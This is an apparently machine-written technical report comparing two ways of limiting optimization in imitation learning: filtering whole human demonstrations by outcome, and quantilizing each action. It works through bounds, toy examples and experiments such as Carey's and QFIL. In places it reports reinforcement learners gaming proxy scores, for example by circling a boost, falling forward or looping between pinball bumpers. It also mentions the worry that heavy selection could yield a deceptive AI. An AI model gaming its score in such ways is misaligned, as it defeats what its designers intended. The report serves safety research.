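# Filtering whole demonstrations by outcome versus quantilizing each human action

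## Quantilizers, demonstrations and the two ways to select

Imitation learning means training an AI system on records of people doing a task so that it acts as they do. This limits how well the system can perform, since a perfect copy of average drivers drives like an average driver. An engineer who wants better performance, but doesn't want the system to pursue the highest score it can find, can have it imitate only the better part of what people do. One way is to train only on the human runs that ended best. Another is to keep all the runs and have the system choose, at each step, from the more promising actions a person might take next. The two methods are equivalent on a one-step task without luck, but ten steps are enough to make them differ.

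A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and people have policies just as programs do. A *trajectory* is one whole run of the task, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Its probability depends on the policy and on how the surroundings respond (the dynamics), so *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) defines the distribution of a run x₁, a₁, …, x_H by both. The *human distribution* is the set of probabilities with which demonstrators produce actions or whole trajectories. *Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action and then uses those predictions to act.

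Both selection methods rank behavior by a score, and scores leave things out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system that learned to score points in the racing game Coastrunners by endlessly circling one boost instead of finishing the race. Harm that the score does not measure is called *hidden cost*. Selecting harder on the score risks selecting for hidden cost too, so it is useful to know how much the hidden cost can increase.

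### Taylor's quantilizer

*Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* covers the case of a single decision. Jessica Taylor wrote it for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to perform, sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q is called a *q-quantilizer*.

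The fraction q refers to a share of the human probability, not a share of the number of actions. Suppose people facing a decision choose A 5% of the time, B 15%, C 50% and D 30%, with expected scores of 10, 8, 5 and 1. The human average is 4.5. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top-scoring 10% of the human probability, which consists of all 5 percentage points from A and 5 of the 15 from B. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives A and B a 50% chance each and an expected score of 9. Carey's formal definition has the same three cases: an action above the cut gets its human probability divided by q, the action at the cut gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. At q = 1, the quantilizer matches the human distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that people sometimes take.

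MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Plain satisficing can fail because handing the whole decision to a ruthless maximizer may also be good enough. A quantilizer limits this risk by drawing at random from the highest-ranked actions instead of taking the best one. It can still choose to hand over the decision, but only at some fixed multiple of the rate at which people would.

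The safety argument depends entirely on that multiple, and the proof takes two lines. Let D(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can be any non-negative number.

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, so

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

The inequality on Q comes straight from the definition, since the quantilizer never does more than divide a human probability by q. The rest is multiplication and adding up. Nobody has to know what the hidden cost is or which actions carry it. In MIRI's figures, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times what the base distribution costs in expectation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Sometimes it really is that bad. If A in the example carries a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions carry none, people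 incur 5 on average and the quantilizer incurs 50. (And if the human baseline is already dreadful, ten times dreadful is not much of a promise.)

Taylor also proved that, among all rules that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as people make it, none has a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer. The example nearly proves this. Each action's probability is capped at D(a)/q, so the highest-scoring rule gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to one, which is what the quantilizer does. The cap is the right thing to hold fixed because it determines the worst case. An adversary who can choose where to place the hidden cost will put all of it on the action whose probability the rule has inflated most, so the worst-case cost factor equals the largest inflation factor. If the rule ever picks something that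 people never do, that factor is infinite. Carey points out that this applies to many ordinary algorithms, namely those that weigh score against resemblance to humans and then settle on one best action. When actions form a continuum, any single action has human probability zero, so the worst-case cost is unbounded.

The condition that c is never negative matters because unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad, and a selection rule can lose the good ones. Carey extends the bound to unmeasured effects that average at least −k among humans and never exceed some benefit c. The quantilizer's average is then no lower than −k/q − c(1 − q)/q. With k = 1, c = 5 and q = 0.1, the floor is −55. The average reaches this floor if nine tenths of human choices bring a hidden benefit of 5, the remaining tenth bring a hidden loss of 55, and the score ranks the bad tenth on top. Carey also shows that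 if hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

### Two measures of distance from human behavior

This report calls the inflation factor in Taylor's proof the *ratio cap*. A method's ratio cap is the largest factor by which it makes any behavior more likely than it is among humans. For a q-quantilizer, the cap is at most 1/q.

A more common measure in machine learning is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it as an average log ratio. For a selected distribution S and the human distribution D,

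KL(S‖D) = Σ S(x) · ln( S(x)/D(x) ),

with the average running over what S does. Natural logarithms make the unit a *nat*; logarithms to base 2 are also common, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes, and give bits. The same text warns that the divergence is not symmetric in general. Here the order matters a great deal: a method that discards some human behavior entirely can sit a modest distance from the human distribution, while the distance in the other direction is infinite, because people do things that the method never does.

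A small KL divergence does not by itself give Taylor's kind of guarantee, because KL is an average and the ratio cap is a maximum. Suppose a policy copies people except that 1% of the time it does something people do once in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but its ratio cap is 10,000. If that rare act is the harmful one, expected hidden cost goes up ten-thousandfold.

Both measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) describes this family, which has an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the ratio cap. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so the KL divergence never exceeds the log of the cap, though it can be much lower. In the four-action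 example, the cap is 10 and its log is 2.30, but the KL divergence is only 1.75 nats because the quantilizer multiplies B's probability by 3.3, not 10.

With a clean cut the gap closes. Keep a set of runs that together have human probability p, and discard every other run. A surviving run that had probability D(τ) now has D(τ)/p, because the survivors have to add up to one. Every survivor is thus exactly 1/p times as likely as before, and the ratio cap is 1/p. The log ratio is log(1/p) for every survivor as well, and the average of a constant is that constant:

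KL(kept runs‖human runs) = log(1/p).

*Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) proves this identity for conditioning on any event of nonzero probability. An appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) includes the related result that no other distribution confined to the kept set has a smaller KL divergence from the original. So if every run must belong to the kept set, keeping those runs in their human proportions changes the human distribution least by this measure.

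### The two procedures

LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a buildable design. One reason to agree is that Taylor's definition leaves open what an "action" is. It could be a single keypress or everything the agent does from start to finish. For tasks with many steps, Carey lets an "action" stand for an entire policy. Filtering whole demonstrations and quantilizing each action come from applying Taylor's idea at different scales.

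The *trajectory filter* needs a collection of human runs, one score for each finished run, and a fraction p.

1. Score every run once, at its end.
2. Sort the runs by score and keep the best fraction p.
3. Train a policy to predict the next action in the kept runs, and let that policy act.

Steps 1 and 2 amount to a quantilizer over whole runs, so Taylor's bound applies with a factor of 1/p. For any hidden cost that depends on the run, however complicated the dependence, the average cost of the kept runs is at most 1/p times the human average. The bound applies to the policy trained in step 3, the *clone*, only to the extent that it reproduces the kept runs.

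The *per-action quantilizer* needs a fraction q and, for each action available in each state, the probability that a human would take it and its expected outcome.

1. In the current state, list the actions a person might take, with their probabilities.
2. For each of them, estimate how the run would end on average if the agent took it now.
3. Sort by that estimate, keep the top fraction q of the probability, and draw one action from it.
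4. Act, observe the next state, and start again.

Taylor's bound also holds here, with a factor of 1/q, when the cost depends on one action in one state. It does not carry over unchanged to a long series of actions, and MIRI mentions that Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Step 2 requires much more than it seems to. Every finished run has an outcome that someone can look up, but an action halfway through a run has only a forecast, which depends on who acts afterwards. A narrow mountain shortcut may have excellent prospects if an expert drives the remaining miles and terrible ones if an average driver does. The natural convention is to assume that a human carries on as usual, since the available data are human runs, but another convention can reverse the ranking.

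In Hopper-RR, one of Carey's test tasks, a person controls a simulated one-legged robot from a keyboard. At every timestep they push each of three joints forward, backward or not at all, which makes 27 possible actions. The score is the robot's average forward lean over the episode, and it is given only at the end. Carey had 3,835 recorded runs, so a filter needs 3,835 scores, one per run. A per-action quantilizer would need, at every timestep, a forecast of the final average lean for each of the 27 actions. The recordings show only the action the player took, so someone has to build a model to estimate the results of the other 26, and its errors go directly into the ranking.

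### The ten-choice task

In a toy task simple enough to count everything exactly, a person makes ten independent choices in a row, each between a better option and a worse one, and picks the better option half the time. Their score is the number of times they pick the better option, so the human average is 5. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs, all equally likely.

Let the filter keep the runs that score 8 or more. Exactly one run scores 10, ten runs score 9 and 45 runs score 8, which makes 56 survivors. Hence p = 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The ratio cap is 1,024/56 = 18.3, and the KL divergence is log(18.3) = 2.91 nats. The mean score of the survivors is (10 + 90 + 360)/56 = 8.21. Moving the threshold trades score against distance:

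| Keep runs scoring at least | Runs kept | p | Ratio cap | KL (nats) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all runs) | 1,024 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 176 | 17.2% | 5.8 | 1.76 | 7.39 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.5% | 18.3 | 2.91 | 8.21 |
| 9 | 11 | 1.1% | 93.1 | 4.53 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 6.93 | 10 |

At a threshold of 8, 45 of the 56 surviving runs still contain two worse choices, and only one is flawless. Suppose the flawless run causes 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. Unfiltered human runs would then cause 0.98 units on average, and filtered runs 17.9, or 18.3 times as much. No other placement of the harm can increase the average by a larger factor, and if the harm were attached to a run that scores 5, the filter would remove it.

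The per-action quantilizer treats each choice separately. Each of the two options has human probability one half, and their expected final scores differ by one point. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer always takes the better option. For larger q, it takes the better option with probability 0.5/q, which is 62.5% at q = 0.8. In the filter's 56 surviving runs, any given choice goes to the better option 46 times, or 82%. The per-action quantilizer reaches the same rate at q = 0.61, with a ratio cap of 1.64 on each choice.

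## The case for keeping whole demonstrations with the best outcomes

Filtering whole runs puts a ratio cap on the entire run, and that cap depends only on the fraction of runs kept. A filter that keeps 5.5% of runs has a cap of 18.3 whether a run is ten choices long or ten thousand, though in a longer run it also changes each choice less. The cap of 1.64 in the ten-choice task is looser over a full run, despite being the smaller number, because it applies to each choice separately and those limits multiply.

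Filtering whole demonstrations matters because harm often takes several steps. A nurse may give one drug in the morning and another in the afternoon that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose this happens in one of every 1,000 human shifts, and a hospital keeps the best 10% of shifts by a score that ignores drug interactions. Then at most one in 100 of the kept shifts contains the dangerous pair, no matter how much time or how many other actions separate the two doses.

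The increase is usually smaller than the cap allows. Suppose the harm in the ten-choice task occurs when someone picks the better option on all of the first three choices, which people do in one run out of eight. Of the 56 runs that score 8 or more, 29 (52%) begin this way. Filtering therefore makes the harm 4.1 times as common, compared with the cap of 18.3 times.

Every kept run is also something a person did from beginning to end, so its steps fit together. One cook salts the soup at the start and another salts it just before serving, and both make good soup. Someone who combines the first cook's start with the second cook's finish serves soup with twice the salt. A collection of whole runs contains no such soup unless somebody actually made it. (A clone might still make it, if it can't tell whether the salt has already gone in.)

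Filtering whole demonstrations can also make imitation easier. *Learning from the Best* (2026) points out that operators of varying skill often respond differently to the same observation, so a clone trained on all of them has to predict more variable actions. Its method, RINSE, ranks robot demonstrations by smoothness of motion and keeps the smoothest. The paper argues that this reduces the variance of the actions in the kept data, which lowers the minimum training error a clone can reach. RINSE doesn't use outcomes, so the argument applies to filtering by outcome only if the people with the best outcomes also act alike, and the two cooks don't.

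### One score per run

Filtering requires only a ranking of finished runs, which a judge can produce by comparing runs in pairs, without giving them meaningful scores. In the ten-choice task, for example, squaring every score would leave the same 56 runs on top.

Ranking actions by expected outcome requires scores for the outcomes as well as their order, because an average depends on the scores' size. Suppose one action always leads to a good ending, and another leads to an excellent ending half the time and a poor one otherwise. If the good, excellent and poor endings score 6, 10 and 0, the safe action has the higher average, 6 to 5. If the excellent ending scores 14 instead, the gamble has the higher average, 7 to 6. A filter would rank the finished runs the same way in both cases, because the order of the endings doesn't change.

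*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) gives a practical reason to favor end-of-run scores when training language models to use software tools. Engineers mostly do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to raise a score. One standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well a run is going. The critic takes up GPU memory and can introduce bias. Another algorithm, GRPO, has no critic but needs several runs from an identical starting point. That is unrealistic in a live system, where an investigation of a security attack may produce one useful run from a state that nobody can easily rebuild. Human demonstrations have the same problem, because a nurse can't work the same shift several times from the same starting point.

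Follow the Winners (FTW) stores past runs, repeatedly draws a small batch, keeps the few with the best final results and trains the model to imitate them. On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, a small model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 35.5% of the time. The published figures for PPO and GRPO are 32.5% and 33.6%, and the paper claims only to match them. The runs come from the model being trained, not from people, so the result is evidence that final scores can be enough to learn from, but not evidence about safety.

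One of their settings, which kept the best three of every five runs, reached a success rate of about 40% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and then collapsed. A Sokoban run either solves the puzzle or doesn't, so whenever fewer than three of the five runs succeeded, the filter kept failures as well, and the model imitated them. Filtering human runs can cause the same problem. If 3% of people succeed at a pass-or-fail task and the engineer keeps the "best" 10%, then 70% of the training data is failures. For pass-or-fail tasks, it makes more sense to keep only the successes, whatever fraction they make up.

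### Carey's experiments

Carey tried the trajectory filter on three simulated tasks. In each, the score that ranked the runs was a proxy that differed from the true score, which measured what the designer wanted. (Carey writes q for the fraction of runs kept, which is p in the terms used here.)

| Task | Human runs | Proxy score | True score | Result of maximizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
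| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is at each timestep | −1 for every timestep | The car stays on the right-hand hill and never finishes |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration of the episode plus distance covered | The robot leans forward and falls over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for time between two bumpers | The ball bounces between the bumpers indefinitely |

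The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car runs by playing the game by hand. For Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer took about four hours to record their runs. Their individual counts in the paper, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to a hundred fewer than the stated total. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public dataset of recorded play. Carey compared the filtered clones with a clone of all the runs, which is plain imitation, and with a reinforcement learning system that maximized the proxy. That system used SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for pinball. The results cover five random seeds.

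The filtered clones beat the reinforcement learners on the true score in all three tasks. The reinforcement learners had high proxy scores, but they got them in the ways listed in the table. These results support filtering, although the comparison somewhat favored it. Carey included Video Pinball because players already knew about the bumper trick, and an optimizer is unlikely to do well on the true score when its proxy has a known exploit.

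The results against plain imitation were much weaker. In Hopper, the clone of the top 1% of runs did substantially better than the clone of all runs, but the clones of larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered clones did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

In the Hopper experiment, the human runs with the most forward lean were better runs because lean was correlated with true performance among them. PPO wasn't confined to human runs, and it learned to make the robot lean a great deal by falling forward. A filter uses a proxy only within the range of what people do, where the proxy can be a good guide even if it is terrible outside that range.

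Several details make the experiments hard to interpret as a test of the theory. The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only clear improvement over imitation is at q = 0.01, which is outside the range in the text. At that setting, the clone learns from 38 runs of Hopper, 9 of Mountain Car, or about 4 games of pinball, which is very little data for an image-processing network. Carey does warn that the clones learn from only a sample of human behavior and only approximate the selected distribution.

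Pinball should have been the filter's best task, since it is the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applies. The bumper penalty can lower the true score but never raise it, whereas the hidden part of the score in the other two tasks has no upper limit. But as q fell, the pinball clones' in-game scores showed no clear trend, while the proxy score rose in Mountain Car and Hopper. If imitating the highest-scoring games doesn't produce higher scores, the clones haven't reproduced what the filter selected for, so pinball is a poor test of whether filtering works.

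The Hopper clone also departs from the theory because it predicted whether a person would push each joint backward, forward or not at all, and then applied the average of its prediction. If people push a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, this clone holds it still, which may be something nobody did. A quantilizer would draw one of the human actions at random. Taylor's bound fails for any policy that does things people never do, so the safety argument doesn't cover the system that produced the best result for filtering.

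Carey's theory treats a whole policy as one option and ranks policies by their returns over an episode, but the experiments rank single runs, so a mediocre player's lucky game can outrank a good player's ordinary one.

### Filtering more than once

An engineer can filter demonstrations, train a clone on those that remain, have the clone generate new runs, and then filter those. This is the *cross-entropy method*, which *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2003) presents as a general approach to optimization and to simulating rare events.

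1. Draw a batch of candidates from the current distribution.
2. Score each of them.
3. Keep the best fraction, called the elite.
4. Fit a new distribution to the elite by making the elite as probable as possible.

The candidates in the cross-entropy method can be policies or episodes. In *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*, Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat searched over policies for navigating a grid and managing an inventory. The *Cross-Entropy Method (CEM)* page in the documentation for skrl, a reinforcement learning library, describes a version that works on episodes. This version computes each episode's total reward, sets a threshold at a chosen percentile and keeps the states and actions from the episodes above it. Applying it to human demonstrations and stopping after one round gives the trajectory filter.

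Stopping after one round is important for safety because the caps multiply across rounds. Suppose each refitted distribution reproduces the elite exactly. In the ten-choice task, a first round that keeps scores of 8 or more leaves 56 equally likely runs, with a cap of 18.3. A second round that keeps the best 11 of those leaves the runs that score 9 or 10 and raises the cap relative to the original human runs to 93.1. A third round that keeps the best of those 11 leaves only the flawless run, at 1,024 times its human probability, so three fairly mild filters together produce a maximizer.

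In practice the method often stops short of the maximum. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran it on policies with two parameters, drawing 500 at a time and keeping the best 50. After repeated rounds, the distribution collapsed and the method settled on a suboptimal policy. When the researchers added constant random noise in every round, it found the optimum from all three starting points. The noise improves optimization, but it also produces behavior that wasn't in the data, which is a hazard for someone who wants to stay close to human behavior.

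FTW has a gentler version of the cut. If an engineer draws stored runs in pairs and keeps the better of each pair, the best run becomes twice as likely to be selected, the same maximum increase as keeping only the top half. But a run just below the middle keeps nearly its original chance of selection, and the KL divergence is 0.19 nats instead of 0.69. The kept runs average the 67th percentile of the original runs, lower than the 75th for a clean cut. de Vries and colleagues accept slower progress because a hard cut on noisy scores can make the effects of that noise permanent.

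Noise in the scores also changes what the filter selects for. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that when the same candidate can get different scores on different tries, keeping a top percentage optimizes a quantile, a score that the candidate exceeds some fixed share of the time, rather than the expected score. A policy that occasionally scores very high can therefore beat one with a higher average. *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on the method's convergence, attributes the bias to the cut, which removes cases where circumstances outside the agent's control went badly, so the next round learns from a sample without them. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average.

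### How much filtering adds to imitation

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this selection achieves very little. He considers drawing many outputs from a generative model, meaning a model trained to produce what people would produce, and keeping the best. To the extent that the result is more capable than an ordinary output, he argues, it is also further from the behavior that made the model trustworthy. The gain is also small for the number of runs required. Keeping the best 1% takes about 100 runs for every one kept and amounts to 6.6 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and each further bit doubles the number of runs. In the ten-choice task, raising the threshold from 8 to 9 adds 0.88 to the mean score and takes five times as many demonstrations for each one kept.

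I think Jermyn is right about the tradeoff, but part of his worry doesn't apply to recorded demonstrations.

Jermyn expects stricter selection from a generative model to produce increasingly capable and unlikely characters, and eventually something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Recordings of last year's nursing shifts can't contain such an AI, so the danger is limited to unusual things that people really did and to whatever the clone gets wrong.

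The distinction matters more for language models, where a prompt can do the selecting. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, notes that a language model can count as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. If people would write a given prompt once in a million times, the cap is a factor of a million, which is too high to guarantee much.

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that he had picked the wrong comparison. According to the commenter, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems built without human data, not safer than generative models, and only when the human data is safe and the task doesn't call for very hard filtering. Carey's results fit both views. Filtering beat the reinforcement learners everywhere, as the reply would suggest, and it beat plain imitation only in Hopper, which is about what Jermyn would expect.

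The same commenter suggested training a student model on the filtered data, so that it can act without drawing a hundred candidates each time. The trajectory filter already does this in its third step, and the engineer gathers the discarded runs only once, during data collection. For Hopper, four hours of play yielded 38 runs in the top 1%, or about six minutes of human time for each run kept. Collecting a hundred demonstrations for every one kept would be very expensive for nursing shifts or surgical operations.

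Another commenter proposed feeding a model's own outputs back into its training data, so that the standard for a good result rises over time. This resembles the cross-entropy method and has the same problem, which is that the cap can grow with each round. If each round keeps the top 5%, the cap can reach 20 after one round, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement seemed better than asking for a superhuman system, but he could imagine an equally gradual path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

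Taylor's proof requires only that the average hidden harm of human actions be finite. A single run can do any amount of harm, although a further comment claims that the guarantee fails unless each action's harm has an upper limit. But an average that depends on very rare disasters is almost impossible to estimate from records. If one shift in a million ends in catastrophe, a hospital with 10,000 recorded shifts will most likely have seen none, so it can't estimate what ten times the human average would be. The commenter who defended quantilizers had a similar concern, and expected unsafe human data to matter more than the statistical tradeoff between filtering and safety.

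## The case for quantilizing each action

A hospital can use its records to measure how often nurses skip the second check of a label when the ward is busy, because single actions recur often enough, but it can't measure the rarest catastrophes this way. The per-action quantilizer sets its limit on single actions. In any situation, it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as a person would.

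A trajectory filter gives no such guarantee for each situation. Suppose a courier company keeps the fastest 5% of its deliveries. One driver in ten gets stuck at roadworks, and the only stuck drivers who finish among the fastest are the one in 1,000 who run a red light. They make up 1 in 10,000 of all deliveries and 1 in 500 of the kept ones, which is 20 times the human rate and within the filter's cap. But every stuck driver in the kept set ran the light, so a clone trained on these deliveries learns to run the light whenever it gets stuck. A per-action quantilizer with q = 5% would run the light at most 2% of the times it got stuck.

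Quantilizing each action also works equally well as the task gets longer. A filter that keeps 5.5% of runs raises the rate of better choices from 50% to 82% in the ten-choice task, but only to about 53% if there are a thousand choices. A per-action quantilizer with q = 0.61 reaches 82% in both cases.

### Independent games with additive costs

Taylor considered a sequence of independent games in which both the scores and the hidden costs add up. "Independent" means that nothing the player does in one game affects the next. If cᵢ is the hidden cost of the action in game i, and the quantilizer handles each game separately, the one-decision bound applies to every term of the sum:

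expected total cost under Q = Σ E_Q[cᵢ] ≤ Σ (1/q) · E_D[cᵢ] = (1/q) × expected total cost under D.

The multiplier in this bound doesn't depend on the number of games. At q = 0.1, the total harm over ten games or ten thousand is at most ten times what it would be with a human playing.

Suppose a shop assistant answers 20 unrelated emails a day. Customers rate the replies and give the highest ratings to those that offer a $5 refund, but the ratings don't account for what refunds cost the shop. Assistants offer refunds in 10% of their replies, so refunds cost the shop $10 on an average day. A 0.1-quantilizer offers a refund in every reply, which costs the shop $100 a day, ten times as much.

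To get the same behavior by filtering whole days, the shop would have to find days on which an assistant offered 20 refunds, which have probability 0.1²⁰, or one day in a hundred billion billion. In general, matching a per-game quantilizer over T games requires p = q^T, and the filter's guarantee weakens to a factor of (1/q)^T. The refunds still cost only $100 a day, because the behavior is the same. The guarantee is weaker because it covers every possible harm, including harms that depend on the whole day, while the factor of ten covers only harms that add up email by email.

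Filtering at a realistic strength is limited here but not wasteful. If the shop keeps the best-rated 10% of days, the kept days average 4.6 refunds and cost $23. A per-email quantilizer with a cap of 2.3 would have the same average and the same cost. But quantilizing is easier to take further if the shop has a model that drafts replies as its assistants would. With 45 drafts per email, at least one offers a refund 99% of the time, so the shop can get very close to 20 refunds a day with 900 drafts.

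### Ordinary actions that are harmful together

Now suppose that the bank freezes the shop's account if the shop pays 20 refunds in one day. Human assistants give individual refunds all the time, but they practically never trigger a freeze. The quantilizer triggers one every day, which is an increase in probability by a factor of 10²⁰, the most that the per-action caps allow when multiplied together.

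The main objection to quantilizing each action is that a series of individually ordinary actions can together cause serious harm. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper gives the example of a system that trades stocks to make money and accidentally crashes the market. One large sale is ordinary on a stock exchange, but a long enough series of them could cause a crash, and limiting each sale does little to prevent the series.

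The strength of the objection depends on how many decisions it takes to cause the harm. If k independent decisions have to go a certain way together, the per-action caps multiply k times, giving a factor of (1/q)^k. For the two drugs that are dangerous only in combination, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make the pair 100 times as common, compared with ten times for a filter that keeps 10% of shifts. Over 20 independent decisions, the largest possible increases in hidden cost are:

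| Decisions needed to cause the harm | Per-action quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Trajectory filter, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

With these settings, the quantilizer has a better guarantee than the filter against harms that take up to four decisions to cause, and a worse one against harms that take five or more. If someone knows that the hidden harms are small and separate, such as refunds, scratches or wasted minutes, quantilizing each action is the better choice. If they know nothing about the harms, the filter is safer.

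The bound requires independent games as well as additive costs. The shop could make the costs add up over moments by recording the frozen account as a cost of the moment when the bank acts. The bound would still fail, because the quantilizer's earlier refunds made that moment far more likely. In most tasks with many steps, actions change which situations come up later.

Both methods assume that people's own behavior has low hidden costs, and the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that this is reasonable. A teacher who specifies a reward may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument works better for single actions than for combinations. A shop owner knows that assistants sometimes give refunds and can account for the expense in the score. It's much easier to forget the case of 20 refunds in a day, because no owner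 has ever seen it.

### Where the rankings come from

The SARSA algorithm, which Carey used for Mountain Car, can estimate from recordings how a run would end if a human carried on after a given action. For each recorded action, it adjusts its estimate toward the reward that followed plus its estimate for the person's next action. Because each update uses the action the person took next, the estimates come to reflect how humans continue.

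The forecasts assume that a human takes over after the current action, but in practice the quantilizer chooses the next action too. This mismatch doesn't push the expected score below the human average. Suppose the quantilizer makes only the first decision and a human makes the rest. The forecasts assume exactly this arrangement, and the quantilizer picks from the actions with the best forecasts, so the expected score can't fall. If the quantilizer also makes the second decision, it again picks from the actions with the best forecasts in whatever situation it has reached, so the expected score can't fall at this step either. The same reasoning covers every later decision, and the gains add up. However, the forecasts undervalue actions that pay off only with expert follow-up, such as the mountain shortcut, so the quantilizer may miss some opportunities.

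This reasoning requires accurate forecasts, and selection makes forecast errors worse. Suppose people choose equally often among 20 equally good actions, and the forecasts are slightly off at random. The top 10% then consists of the two actions with the largest errors in their favor. The quantilizer chooses each of them ten times as often as people do, with no improvement in results. If one of them is harmful, the shop or hospital is exposed to that harm ten times as often.

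Taylor's proof also limits the forecast errors among the actions the quantilizer selects. The square of a forecast's error is never negative, so it can replace the hidden cost c in the proof. The average squared error among the selected actions is therefore at most 1/q times the average among human actions. At q = 0.1, typical errors can be up to about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as large among the selected actions as among human actions.

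### Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, described a practical method that comes very close to a per-action quantilizer. QFIL belongs to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. The basic version has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict what the demonstrator does in each state.
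2. Estimate the value of each action with SARSA.
3. For each state, draw 100 actions from the model in step 1, estimate their values, and set a bar that a fraction τ of them fail to clear.
4. Keep every recorded action whose estimated value clears the bar for its state.
5. Train a policy to imitate the kept actions.

At τ = 0.9, about 10% of the recorded actions remain. Ideally, step 5 produces the demonstrator's policy with every action below the bar removed and the remaining probabilities divided by 1 − τ. This is a per-action quantilizer with q = 1 − τ.

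QFIL sets a different threshold in each state, which is the main practical difference from a trajectory filter. A trajectory filter throws away a bad run, including any clever recovery within it. QFIL keeps the best actions people took in bad situations, so the policy has something to imitate when it ends up in one.

An engineer can also repeat the process by estimating how runs would end if the new policy carried on, then filtering again. The limit on each action stays at 1/(1 − τ) instead of multiplying with each round, as it does in the cross-entropy method, because QFIL always filters the original recordings and sets its threshold using the original demonstrator.

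Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much one round improves the score. It equals the estimated gain minus penalties for errors in the forecasts, for imitating from less data, and for the new policy visiting different states. The experiments on simulated robots used a discount factor of 0.99, which means that each step counts for 1% less than the one before. With that discount factor, the third penalty alone exceeds the largest possible gain unless τ is below about 0.5%, even with perfect forecasts and unlimited data. The experiments used values of τ of 50% or more, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement in them.

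According to the paper, its bound is probably much too pessimistic about the change in states. The argument about handing over one decision at a time supports this, since it shows that perfect forecasts do not lower the score at any τ. Neither result limits hidden cost.

The experiments are more encouraging. They used D4RL, a collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, and compared QFIL with %BC, which clones the runs with the highest scores and is therefore a trajectory filter. Some of the results, with higher scores being better:

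| Task and recordings | Clone of all runs | Trajectory filter (%BC) | QFIL, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, medium skill | 68.6 | 73.7 | 83.7 |
| Two-legged walker, medium-skill training history | 26.2 | 61.8 | 55.0 |
| One-legged hopper, medium-skill training history | 23.2 | 77.0 | 94.6 |
| One-legged hopper, medium and expert runs | 49.1 | 110.1 | 107.6 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 60.3 | 57.3 | 91.0 |
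| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0.3 | 0.7 | 13.3 |

QFIL had the higher average on 10 of the 12 walking and hopping datasets and on 5 of the 6 mazes. On the three datasets that mixed in expert runs, the two methods scored within four points of each other. This makes sense, because keeping the excellent runs works well when the recordings already include many of them. Repeated rounds helped most in the medium mazes, raising QFIL's score from 13 to 60 on one dataset and from 4 to 61 on the other.

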